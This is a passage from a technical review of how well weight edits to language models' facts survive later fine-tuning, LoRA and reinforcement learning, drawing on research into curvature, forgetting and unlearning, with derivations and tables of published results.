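If S is the identity matrix, the numerator is the same disturbance to ordinary text that ROME minimises. In general, an edit can have low curvature because it responds to rare inputs or because it changes the output in directions that barely affect the loss.

CrispEdit trains the edit by gradient descent. At each step it rotates the gradient into the eigenbases of C and S, removes every component whose two eigenvalues have a product above a cut-off, and rotates the result back. It then applies Adam to this projected gradient, so the finished edit may not lie exactly in the low-curvature subspace.

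Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's null space lies inside the null space of Γ. If a change to one matrix produces zero output for every input in the sample, it cannot change the model's outputs on that sample. J times the change is therefore zero for every example, and so is Γ times the change. The reverse doesn't hold, because a change may alter the matrix's output without affecting the loss.

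The proof covers one layer and exact null spaces. In practice both methods use cut-offs, and then neither method's set of allowed directions has to contain the other's. Suppose the input eigenvalues are 100 for a common input and 1 for a rare one, and the output eigenvalues are 50 for a sensitive output and 0.1 for an insensitive one. With a cut-off of 20 on the product of the two eigenvalues, CrispEdit can write from the common input to the insensitive output (100 × 0.1 = 10) but not from the rare input to the sensitive output (1 × 50 = 50). AlphaEdit applies its cut-off to the input eigenvalue alone, so a cut-off between 1 and 100 blocks the first edit and allows the second (derived here).

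In the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second language model judged the answers that the edited model wrote freely. For the zsRE facts, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Edited facts, question template | Edited facts, bare question | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
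| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

The capability scores come from 200 questions per test, so the small gain on GSM8K could be chance, but AlphaEdit's losses are too large for that. CrispEdit did worse than AlphaEdit on WikiBigEdit, another set of facts, with 28.4% of the bare questions answered correctly compared with 73.9%. With a stricter cut-off, where the deleted directions made up 99% of the total curvature instead of 70%, success on zsRE with the template fell from 80.5% to 37.8%.

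None of the experiments fine-tunes an edited model on a new task. The closest experiment uses a sequential version of the method, which makes the edits in batches of 100. After each batch, it adds the curvature of the new edits' loss to C and S, so that later batches avoid directions that would damage earlier ones. After all 3,000 edits, the model still answered 71.1% of the zsRE questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't filter its gradients this way, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the edits would survive it.

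Under the decay model, CrispEdit's edits should resist fine-tuning on text like the reference sample. C and S may be quite different for mathematics or code, so an editor can recompute both on the planned fine-tuning data and put them into the formula above before training starts.

### Whether training happens in a few sharp directions

Low-curvature edits would be safe if training hardly moved the weights in flat directions. An early finding seemed to support this. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers and tracked the Hessian's top *k* eigenvectors, where *k* is the number of classes. Soon after training began, nearly all of the squared gradient lay in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors. That subspace then changed little, while the one spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The researchers suggested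 that learning may happen mostly in the small, stable subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small networks, one of them a transformer, until over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp subspace. The loss then stopped falling if they kept only the part of each update inside that subspace, but fell as fast as in normal training if they kept only the part outside it, even though this discarded most of each update.

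They traced the alignment to gradient noise. It vanished almost as soon as they computed gradients on the full training set and returned when they went back to small batches. They explain this with a two-weight example, in which the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and the weights are (0.01, 0.5). The gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, yet x contributes only 0.05 to the remaining loss and y contributes 0.125. A tiny random step in the sharp direction, x, creates a large gradient, and the next steps merely undo that step.

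Later experiments agree. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, repeated the test on a two-layer transformer and then scaled the two parts of the update separately. Enlarging the sharp part caused spikes in the loss, while tripling the flat part made training much faster. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training only in the flat subspace from the start often matched normal accuracy, but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. (Terms vary in this literature: the "bulk" in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) is a different subspace, in which training fails.)

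An edit in a flat direction is therefore somewhat protected from being pulled back, but training can still move it. Training makes its lasting progress in flat directions, and Song and colleagues found that Adam and momentum enlarge the part of the update that lies in them. There are millions of flat directions, so an edit may still lie far from the ones a particular task uses. All of these tests trained networks from random weights, and fine-tuning a large language model may behave differently.

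The direction of training therefore can't be predicted from curvature alone. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) instead ranks Hessian directions by their share of the squared gradient. An editor could compute the same share for E as ⟨G, E⟩² / (‖G‖²‖E‖²), where G is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Song and colleagues' result is a reason to average G over many batches first, since the gradient from a single batch may be mostly noise.

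### Flatter solutions and relearning

Researchers have tested the second curvature mainly in unlearning, which trains a model to lose some of its knowledge. A relearning attack tries to recover that knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few examples of it.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, defend against it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary unlearning minimises a forget loss ℓ, which is low when the knowledge is gone. SAM minimises the highest value of ℓ within a distance ρ of the current weights. To first order that value is

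ℓ + ρ‖∇ℓ‖

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of ℓ. If the attacker's loss is −ℓ, its first step follows this same gradient, so SAM directly penalises the attacker's initial progress.

They applied this to a 7-billion-weight model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The unlearning method was NPO, which treats the forget examples as answers to avoid. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered wrongly, so higher numbers mean the knowledge stayed removed:

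| Method | Before the attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| NPO with SAM | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 59 |

SAM's advantage shrank from 13 points to 8 as the attacker used more examples, but grew to 22 when the attacker repeated the same 20 examples. Using SAM lowered the MMLU score by two points. Penalising curvature directly, adding random changes to the weights during unlearning and averaging the weights over training also helped, though less than SAM in most of the attacks.

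Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned on 60 examples of unrelated text (news, school mathematics or film reviews). The model unlearned with SAM again regained less of the removed knowledge. This is their closest test to ordinary later training, although 60 examples make a very short run. SAM protected less when the unlearning method changed only three layers, and they suggest that the attacker could work around those layers by changing others. Weight edits, too, usually change only a few layers.

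Flatness can also protect knowledge that should stay. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) used gradient ascent to make image classifiers forget 15% of their training data by raising the loss on it. Models first trained with SAM kept 47.2% accuracy on the remaining data, compared with 24.9% for ordinary models. Models trained long past the point of fitting their data did even better, so flatness was not the whole explanation.

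*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) shows that a flatter forget loss isn't better for every purpose. Tang and Khanna prove for a simple image network that, on the data to be forgotten, SAM loses its usual resistance to memorising noise. Their best method uses SAM for the retained data but makes the solution sharper for the forgotten data. This doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues' relearning tests, because Tang and Khanna judge forgetting by other measures, such as whether an outsider can tell which images were in the training set.

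SAM also protects only against weight changes within the distance ρ, and fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond that. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, use SAM for both the retained and the forgotten data, and warn that the resulting robustness does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

Under plain gradient descent, an attacker can also compensate for a uniformly flatter loss by raising the learning rate. If every curvature falls to a quarter, quadrupling the learning rate restores every factor 1 − ηλ to its old value (derived here). Adam does much of this automatically. A convincing test of a flatter solution should therefore let the attacker tune the learning rate. A large ratio between the highest and lowest curvatures does slow the attacker, because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate and the flattest then takes longest to recover. *Efficient Unlearning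 through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proves an upper limit on the delay that depends on this ratio and on the forget-set loss after unlearning. The proof assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which a large network's loss generally does not.

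## Comparing LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning can teach a model the same task through very different updates U. LoRA limits the rank of U, while reinforcement learning usually changes fewer of the stored weights than supervised training does. Studies of these differences have mostly measured pretrained abilities, newly learned tasks or the weights themselves. None of the experiments below used an edited model, so we have to derive what their results imply for edits.

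### LoRA's first step

LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, U = BA. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. By the chain rule, the gradient is GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Because B starts at zero, the first step leaves A unchanged and sets B to −ηGAᵀ, so

U = −ηGAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have produced −ηG. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) derives the same step, with a constant from LoRA's scale factor that doesn't affect the comparisons here.

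The matrix AᵀA mixes input directions. For one training token with input x and error signal δ, full fine-tuning changes the output at the key k by −ηδ(x · k), whereas LoRA changes it by

−ηδ(Ax · Ak)

A key perpendicular to x is therefore safe under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. It is not safe under LoRA, because the LoRA matrix A maps thousands of dimensions to only q dimensions, and perpendicular vectors seldom stay perpendicular after that mapping.

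To find the size of this leak, let A have independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1/q, and let x and k have length 1. Any other variance would rescale all the effects equally. The average of Ax · Ax is 1, so on average LoRA changes the output at x as much as full fine-tuning does. If k is perpendicular to x, Ax · Ak is a sum of q independent products, each with mean zero and variance 1/q², so the sum has standard deviation 1/√q (derived here).

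The leak comes with a much larger update. LoRA's update has the row vector AᵀAx in place of x, and its typical length is √(1 + (n + 1)/q), where n is the number of entries in a key (derived here). For the 6,400 entries of a key in GPT2-XL, the values are:

| LoRA rank q | Typical disturbance at a perpendicular key, relative to the average effect on x | Norm of U, relative to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
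| 8 | 0.35 | 28.3 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 10.1 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 5.1 |

The two columns match. A row vector of length 28.3 pointing in a random direction has a typical component of 28.3/√6,400, or 0.35, along any one direction.

In the two-input example, ten steps of full fine-tuning on the common input (1, 0) gave U = (−0.5, 0) and lowered the output at the key (0.6, 0.8) by 0.3. If LoRA takes the same steps with A frozen at the single row (1, 0.5), then U = (−0.5, −0.25) and the output falls by 0.5. With A frozen at (1, −0.5) instead, the output falls by only 0.1. By the formula of Glass and colleagues, LoRA training reverses 20% of the ideal projection edit (0, 1.25) with the first A and strengthens the edit by 20% with the second. Full fine-tuning did not change that edit's weights.

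LoRA can change the weights along the rare directions that null-space edits rely on, even if no training input has a component there. This leak could explain damage to those edits under LoRA, but that is a hypothesis rather than an experimental finding. The leak alone doesn't explain why AlphaEdit's edits fared worse than MEMIT's, because it is the same for both methods for a given U and key. Researchers could test for the leak by repeating one LoRA run with different random matrices A and the same data in the same order. If the leak matters, the set of edits that fail should change.

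### After the first step

*FLORA* (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024) analyses longer runs with plain gradient descent. If the learning rate η is small, A hardly changes, and the update is approximately −η(ΣG)AᵀA, where ΣG is the sum of the gradients over all steps and A is the initial matrix. Every step uses the same random mixing, so the leak does not average out.

One experiment tested the approximation in a small network that classified pictures of clothes, with rank-8 LoRA on its first layer. Training only B worked about as well as training both of LoRA's matrices. Drawing a new random projection matrix at each step came close to full training, so LoRA's shortfall came from its fixed projection.

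If a key k is perpendicular to every training input, LoRA training leaves Ak exactly unchanged, because the gradient for A is BᵀG, whose rows are combinations of training inputs. The disturbance at k is therefore B times a vector fixed by A's random initialization. This result is derived here and assumes plain gradient descent without weight decay.

Most people train LoRA with Adam, which slightly increases the disturbance at perpendicular keys at the first step. If Adam moves each entry of B by the sign of its gradient, the relative disturbance is about 1.25/√q for rank q, or 0.44 at rank 8 (derived here).

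The leak comes from A's random initialization rather than from LoRA's low rank. If the rows of A were combinations of the training inputs, Ak would be zero for every key k perpendicular to those inputs, and the leak would disappear (derived here). *LoRA-GA²* (2026) recommends aligning A with the gradient directions that persist throughout full fine-tuning, so that LoRA learns the task better.

### Intruder dimensions

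Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. They define an intruder dimension as a singular direction of the trained matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular direction is below a chosen threshold, and they look mainly for intruders with large singular values. An intruder can lie within the span of the original directions, because an even mixture of n perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/√n with each of them.

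In RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, LoRA training on six tasks put intruders among the ten leading directions at ranks up to 16. In Llama-2-7B, trained on code or mathematics, LoRA did so at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did so in either model. LoRA training on mathematics at rank 2,048 also produced no intruders among those directions.

The large norm of low-rank updates fits this pattern, but the random mixing by A cannot be the whole explanation, because A mixes input directions and their algorithm compares output directions. The number of high-ranking intruders also fell sharply when they set all of A's singular values to 1, froze A and trained only B. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between singular values.

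To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, they shrank the leading intruder in each matrix after training. Here forgetting means the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data:

| Model and LoRA rank | Intruder's remaining size | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
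| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Shrinking an original singular direction of similar size increased forgetting instead. This control is weaker than it looks because it removes something the model had before fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would shrink an equally large part of the update that contains no intruder. The experiment still shows that much of the harm to pretraining ability comes from a part of the update that often contributes little to performance on the new task.

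An edit may respond differently. If the edited matrix acquires an intruder σuvᵀ, with singular value σ, output direction u and input direction v, it adds σu(v · k) to the matrix's output at the edit's key k. An intruder can therefore damage general text without affecting the edit if v is perpendicular to k.

### When LoRA forgets less

The idea that LoRA preserves more of a model goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the score was 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256. After training on example instructions for coding, it was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. After 16 passes through example instructions for mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 with full fine-tuning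 and 0.567 with LoRA. Forgetting also depended on LoRA's rank.

LoRA had often learned the new task less well than full fine-tuning, which could explain why it forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa models with equal task accuracy, and LoRA still forgot less. But at large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

The order also reversed when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. This setup matches what people do when they repeatedly fine-tune a model with LoRA and merge the result.

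LoRA can cause substantial forgetting even after training on one task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a large drop in performance on earlier material and recovered about four percentage points by penalizing weight changes in directions of high estimated curvature.

These results concern pretrained abilities and earlier tasks, so they don't show which rank is best for an edit. Training at a lower rank often causes less forgetting after a single task, but in the first-step derivation it produces a larger relative leak at keys perpendicular to the training inputs.

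### A law that links forgetting to an angle

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for how much of an old task a model forgets when LoRA trains it on a new one:

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

Here θ is the smallest principal angle between the subspaces that the two tasks' gradients span, and α and β are fitted constants. On synthetic gradient matrices with chosen angles, the fitted values were α = 1.93 and β = −0.07, and forgetting had a correlation of 0.994 with 1 − cos²θ. Forgetting barely changed across ranks 1 to 32, with a standard deviation of 0.84% of the mean.

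Steele then trained real models on sequences of tasks. Split-CIFAR100 divides 100 kinds of photograph into ten tasks, and the GLUE sequence consists of five language tasks. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| LoRA rank | Split-CIFAR100 | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 12.7 | 10.8 |

The standard deviation of forgetting across ranks was 18.5% of the mean for the photographs and 9.9% for GLUE. Steele describes forgetting as approximately independent of rank, but for the photographs it rose by more than half between ranks 4 and 8. Three ranks and three to five random seeds are too few to rule out a real effect of rank.

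The sign of α is a bigger problem. The term 1 − cos²θ is 0 for aligned subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones, so a positive α means that tasks with less in common interfere more. This contradicts the usual account, in which a new task damages an old one through the directions they share. Steele acknowledges the conflict and attributes the sign to the experiments, in which more diverse tasks were also easier to forget.

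The proof doesn't support the formula either. It first bounds forgetting by a term proportional to cos θ plus a constant, which falls as the tasks separate. The next line replaces this bound with a term in 1 − cos²θ, which rises as the tasks separate and doesn't follow from the first bound.

The real data also show the opposite pattern. Across pairs of photograph tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.51, so more separated tasks tended to be forgotten less. Steele suggests that similar tasks are forgotten less because they transfer more easily, but that would produce a positive correlation. Analysing the layers separately gave a correlation of 0.525, with six of seven layers positive. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 8 to 10 task pairs. Steele notes that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.9.

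Steele also tested O-LoRA, a method meant to keep tasks perpendicular, and found no significant benefit. But O-LoRA barely increased the average angle, from 1.05 to 1.06 radians (about 60°), so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger angle would help.

### Why the middle angles can be worst

An older theory explains how both similar and unrelated tasks can be safe. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a linear model that learns one task completely and then another. They assume that a single set of weights, of length at most 1, would solve both. For tasks separated by one angle θ, average forgetting after the second task is at most

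½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

This is zero at 0° and 90° and highest at 45°.

The case of one input per task shows where the two factors come from. Let the first task's input be k and the second's x, both of length 1. After the model learns the first task, its error on x is at most sin θ, because the tasks agree and similar inputs leave little to learn. Correcting that error changes the output at k by the error times cos θ. The squared change is therefore at most sin²θ cos²θ, and averaging over the two tasks gives the factor of ½. Steele's formula includes 1 − cos²θ, which measures how much remains to learn, but omits cos²θ, which measures how much the correction affects the output at k.

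The angles between Steele's photograph tasks ranged from 45° to 71°. Over that range, the bound of Evron and colleagues falls from 0.125 to 0.047 (calculated here), which matches the negative sign of the raw correlation. This match is only suggestive, because the bound is for a linear model, which is much simpler than the networks Steele trained.

Edits can violate the assumption that the tasks agree. If an edit installs a false answer and the fine-tuning text gives the true one, the error on x stays large however similar x is to the key. Only the factor cos θ then limits the damage, so the damage is greatest at 0° (derived here). The usual account, that more overlap means more disturbance, therefore holds for edits that conflict with the training text.

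### Predicting the change in old outputs

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, predict how each output on an old task A will change when a model learns a new task B. Let J_A list how much each output on A changes with each trainable weight, and let J_B do the same for B. Both use the weights from before the new training. The predicted change is

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

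where K_AB = J_AJ_Bᵀ, K_BB = J_BJ_Bᵀ, λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, and r_B is the model's output on B minus the target. K_AB plays the part that the overlap x · k played earlier. For a linear model with one input per task and no penalty, the formula reduces to −(x · k)r/‖x‖², where r is the single entry of r_B (derived here).

The formula is exact when the outputs change linearly with the weights, training runs until it converges and the loss is squared error. Training only a linear final layer on top of a frozen network can meet these conditions. In that setting, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was within about 0.00001 of 1 for a frozen vision transformer on ten photograph tasks, and 0.994 for ResNet-18, an older network. The similarity also exceeded 0.99 when all layers of small networks were trained on handwritten digits (Split-MNIST)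 and photographs (Split-CIFAR-10).

Between one and six directions carried 50% to 90% of the squared change. Each direction is a combination of outputs, given by an eigenvector of K_AA = J_AJ_Aᵀ. To test whether any disturbance would be this concentrated, Hidekel and Raviv replaced the new task's errors with random numbers of the same overall size. On the digits, the effective number of directions rose from 1.6 to 123, out of 500, so the concentration depends on the particular errors the new task corrects.

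The vulnerable directions move during training. After four further tasks, they had turned by an average of 25.9° for the digits, with some turning as much as 83°, and by an average of 34.0° for the photographs. A prediction made before a long series of training runs therefore goes out of date.

Predicting the amount of forgetting was harder than predicting its direction. The norm of K_AB had a rank correlation of 0.88 with actual forgetting on Split-MNIST, but only 0.36 on Split-CIFAR-10, which could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weaker correlation to the Split-CIFAR-10 networks departing further from linearity. They expect the same difficulty with full fine-tuning of deep networks, and add that language models violate the assumption of squared-error loss because their training loss is based on token probabilities.

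An editor could still compute K_AB with edited prompts as task A and fine-tuning examples as task B. Unlike a comparison of input vectors, K_AB covers every trainable matrix, including those before and after the edited one. These experiments tested it on image tasks that the networks had learned by training, so its accuracy for edits is unknown.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

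*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. When the researchers trained only the weights that had changed in a first run, they got almost the same model.

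They attribute the difference mainly to the training text. In reinforcement learning, models usually train on responses close to what they would already write. This fits the outer-product rule, because a token that already has a high probability tends to produce a small error signal. Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses from the model itself also gave sparse updates, so the objective alone doesn't explain the difference.

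The share of unchanged weights depends on how one counts. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with gaps between neighbouring values that grow with the size of the weight. A fixed tolerance can treat a real change in a small weight as no change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, scaled the tolerance to each weight, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Their figures for the same published models differ:

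| Model | Training | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, scaled tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement, mathematics | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement, code | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Supervised training can also leave more of a model's weights unchanged than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues list a supervised model with 60.4% unchanged and a reinforcement-trained one with 46.5%.

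Zhu and colleagues show that many of the "unchanged" weights received updates too small for bfloat16 to store. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

### Where those changes lie

Zhu and colleagues also measured principal angles between the leading singular subspaces before and after training. Reinforcement learning rotated these subspaces only slightly and left the singular values nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The contrast held for two versions of a 14-billion-weight model with similar scores in mathematics. This alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning tends to change weights in different directions, because a smaller update also rotates the subspaces less.

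They therefore looked at which individual weights changed. They built a low-rank approximation of each matrix from its leading singular directions and called the largest entries of that approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Storage precision probably contributes, since a smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight.

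Zhu and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, they allowed reinforcement learning to update only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total. The model's behaviour moved away from the original at nearly the same rate as in an unrestricted run, and accuracy was comparable. Updating only the principal half of the weights worked worst. They attribute this pattern to the fact that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly, which favours directions of low curvature.

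Separate runs tend to change the same weights. In the down-projection matrix of one middle layer, 58.5% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 45.3% expected by chance. Yet Wu and colleagues found that the updates from two runs were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Both can be true because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. Unrelated updates with millions of entries are nearly perpendicular by chance, so the result doesn't show that anything in training kept them apart.

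### What sparse updates mean for an edit

Leaving most weights unchanged doesn't by itself protect an edit. Suppose an update changes randomly chosen weights by independent amounts with mean zero. The expected squared disturbance at the edit's key is then ‖U‖²‖k‖²/n, where ‖U‖ is the norm of the update and n is the number of entries in the key k (derived here). This doesn't depend on the share of weights changed, so a sparse update and a dense one of the same norm do equal damage on average. Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning protects edits only if its updates have a smaller norm. Its updates are also nearly full rank, so they send fewer input directions to zero than a LoRA update does.

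Training that avoids the leading singular directions of W can still overwrite an edit. The singular directions describe how strongly W responds to an input, while the key covariance C describes how often that input occurs in ordinary text. An input direction can be rare and still produce a strong response, so a small rotation of the singular directions doesn't show whether training has changed the weights in AlphaEdit's null space.

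For an output projection edit, dᵀU is again the quantity to measure. Even a small update could restore the output along d if writing along d raised the reward. Only testing the edited model after reinforcement learning can show whether the behaviour returns.

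## Testing factual edits after fine-tuning

A fall in success on edited prompts doesn't show by itself that fine-tuning undid the edits. The training may have damaged the whole model, and even a model without edits gets some of the prompts right. A sound test compares four models and follows every edit through them:

1. Start from a base model and make three more: an edited-only model, a fine-tuned-only model, and an edited-then-fine-tuned model. Use the same training data in the same order for both fine-tuning runs.
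2. Put every edited prompt to all four models and record each result separately.
3. Among the edits that worked before fine-tuning, count those that fail afterwards.
4. Test facts from pretraining that no editor has changed in the same way.
5. Match the amount of training across the models in a comparison, and repeat it with several random seeds.

A model that was fine-tuned but never edited provides the baseline for testing whether edits survive. Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 100 CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL, and then trained all the model's weights on other tasks. Afterwards, the model preferred the inserted answer on 19% of the edited prompts. GPT2-XL also scored 19% after the same training without any edits, so the edits no longer had a measurable effect.

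The count in step 3 leads to what Cheng and colleagues call the edit flip ratio. It is the number of edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it, divided by the number that worked before. If a study reports only success rates, p before training and p′ after it, the flip ratio f must still satisfy (derived here)

(p − p′)/p ≤ f ≤ (1 − p′)/p

and lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit applies if no failed edit starts working, and the upper limit if all of them do. For example, if 90 of 100 edits work before training and 80 work after it, between 11% and 22% of the successful edits have flipped.

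### Comparing two answers is easier than generating one

CounterFact's efficacy test compares the new answer only with the original one, so an edit can pass even if the model never gives the new answer. In Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, the edit replaced Microsoft with Apple. After 0.8 of a pass through the training text, Intel had become more likely than Apple, and Microsoft was no longer among the top three answers. The edit would still pass because Apple was more likely than Microsoft, even though the model would answer Intel.

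Cheng and colleagues found similar failures. Given "Laurent Cars was employed in", one base model answered Paris, the edited model answered Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered London. A test that compares only Philadelphia with Paris would miss the London answer.

Whether edits appear to survive fine-tuning can depend on the test. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA training raised the success rate on CounterFact from 98.9% to 99.2% but lowered it on zsRE from 89.8% to 50.0%. The zsRE test requires the new answer to rank above every other answer. Because the two datasets contain different facts, a fair comparison would apply both tests to the same edits.

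The zsRE scores probably include partial credit. With 100 edits, the share that succeeded would be a whole percentage, but the published scores include values such as 76.30%. Credit for each correct token in a longer answer would explain these values and help explain why GPT-J scored 23.5% on zsRE before any editing. With partial credit, the limits on the flip ratio still hold, but they describe the share of the initial credit that training removed.

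### Decay by method, model and type of training

Cheng and colleagues tested 254 configurations. They edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, making 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. Then they applied full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The main training data came from eight sets of commonsense questions.

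The success rates for 100 zsRE edits show how much the outcome depends on the combination:

| Model and training | MEMIT, before → after | AlphaEdit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2, LoRA | 86.0% → 76.3% | 93.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama2, full | 86.0% → 22.7% | 93.3% → 21.8% |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 99.1% → 88.8% | 99.3% → 84.7% |
| GPT-J, full | 99.1% → 98.0% | 99.3% → 98.5% |
| GPT2-XL, LoRA | 80.0% → 58.4% | 97.2% → 67.8% |
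| GPT2-XL, full | 80.0% → 81.2% | 97.2% → 18.0% |

Fine-tuning Llama2 with LoRA clearly removed more of the initial credit for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT. By the limits above, the loss was 38% to 45% for AlphaEdit and 11% to 28% for MEMIT. Emergent edits can't account for the difference, because the two ranges don't overlap.

That difference is not general. The next table gives the average fall in success across the three numbers of edits, as a percentage of the success rate before training (calculated here):

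| Method and training | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | Llama2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, LoRA | 19% | 46% | 7% |
| AlphaEdit, LoRA | 25% | 43% | 43% |
| MEMIT, full | 3% | −2% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit, full | 6% | 73% | 74% |

With LoRA on GPT2-XL, MEMIT's edits lost slightly more than AlphaEdit's. With full fine-tuning, the two methods differed greatly only on GPT2-XL.

Success fell by an average of 38% with full fine-tuning, 30% with LoRA and 29% with DoRA across all three models and both methods. Full fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the success on Llama2 but hardly any on GPT-J, so its average is a poor guide to any one model.

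Unequal training may explain part of this contrast. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the models learned the commonsense tasks less well with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Unedited GPT-J averaged 37% on the eight tasks after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA, and unedited Llama2 averaged 55% and 80% (averages calculated here). GPT-J's edits may therefore have survived full fine-tuning because the model learned little from it.

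Llama2 may have lost edits partly because of general damage to the model. After 100 MEMIT edits and full fine-tuning, its task average was 36%. After 1,000 edits, its success rate on the edited zsRE prompts was 10%, well below the 23.5% that GPT-J scored with no edits. Testing Llama2 on facts it learned in pretraining could show whether training had damaged factual recall in general or mainly the edits.

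MEND's results were more uniform. After 1,000 zsRE edits, DoRA training lowered MEND's success by 23% to 27% on all four models. On CounterFact, MEND's success was below 1% even before fine-tuning, so that dataset isn't useful for measuring how well its edits last.

The training text also affected edit success. Cheng and colleagues repeated six configurations with HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, and in five of them edit success was lower than after training on commonsense questions. The largest gap was on GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, where success was 75.6% after HotpotQA and 89.9% after the commonsense questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that text rich in facts does more damage to edits. This fits the rule that training inputs disturb a key more when they overlap with it, but six comparisons can't separate the effect of the text's factual content from the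 effects of its other features.

The hand-picked examples suggest that the inserted answer may affect whether an edit survives fine-tuning. Surviving answers included common words such as "English" and "piano", while the model lost "Lecanorales", an order of lichens.

### Which published figures to use

The averages above come from the published success rates, because the paper's table of relative losses swaps the columns for LoRA and DoRA. The swap probably explains why the paper describes DoRA as slightly better at removing edits, when the success rates show that LoRA is better.

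Some success rates also look like copying errors:

- For Llama2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits, the CounterFact row repeats the zsRE row.
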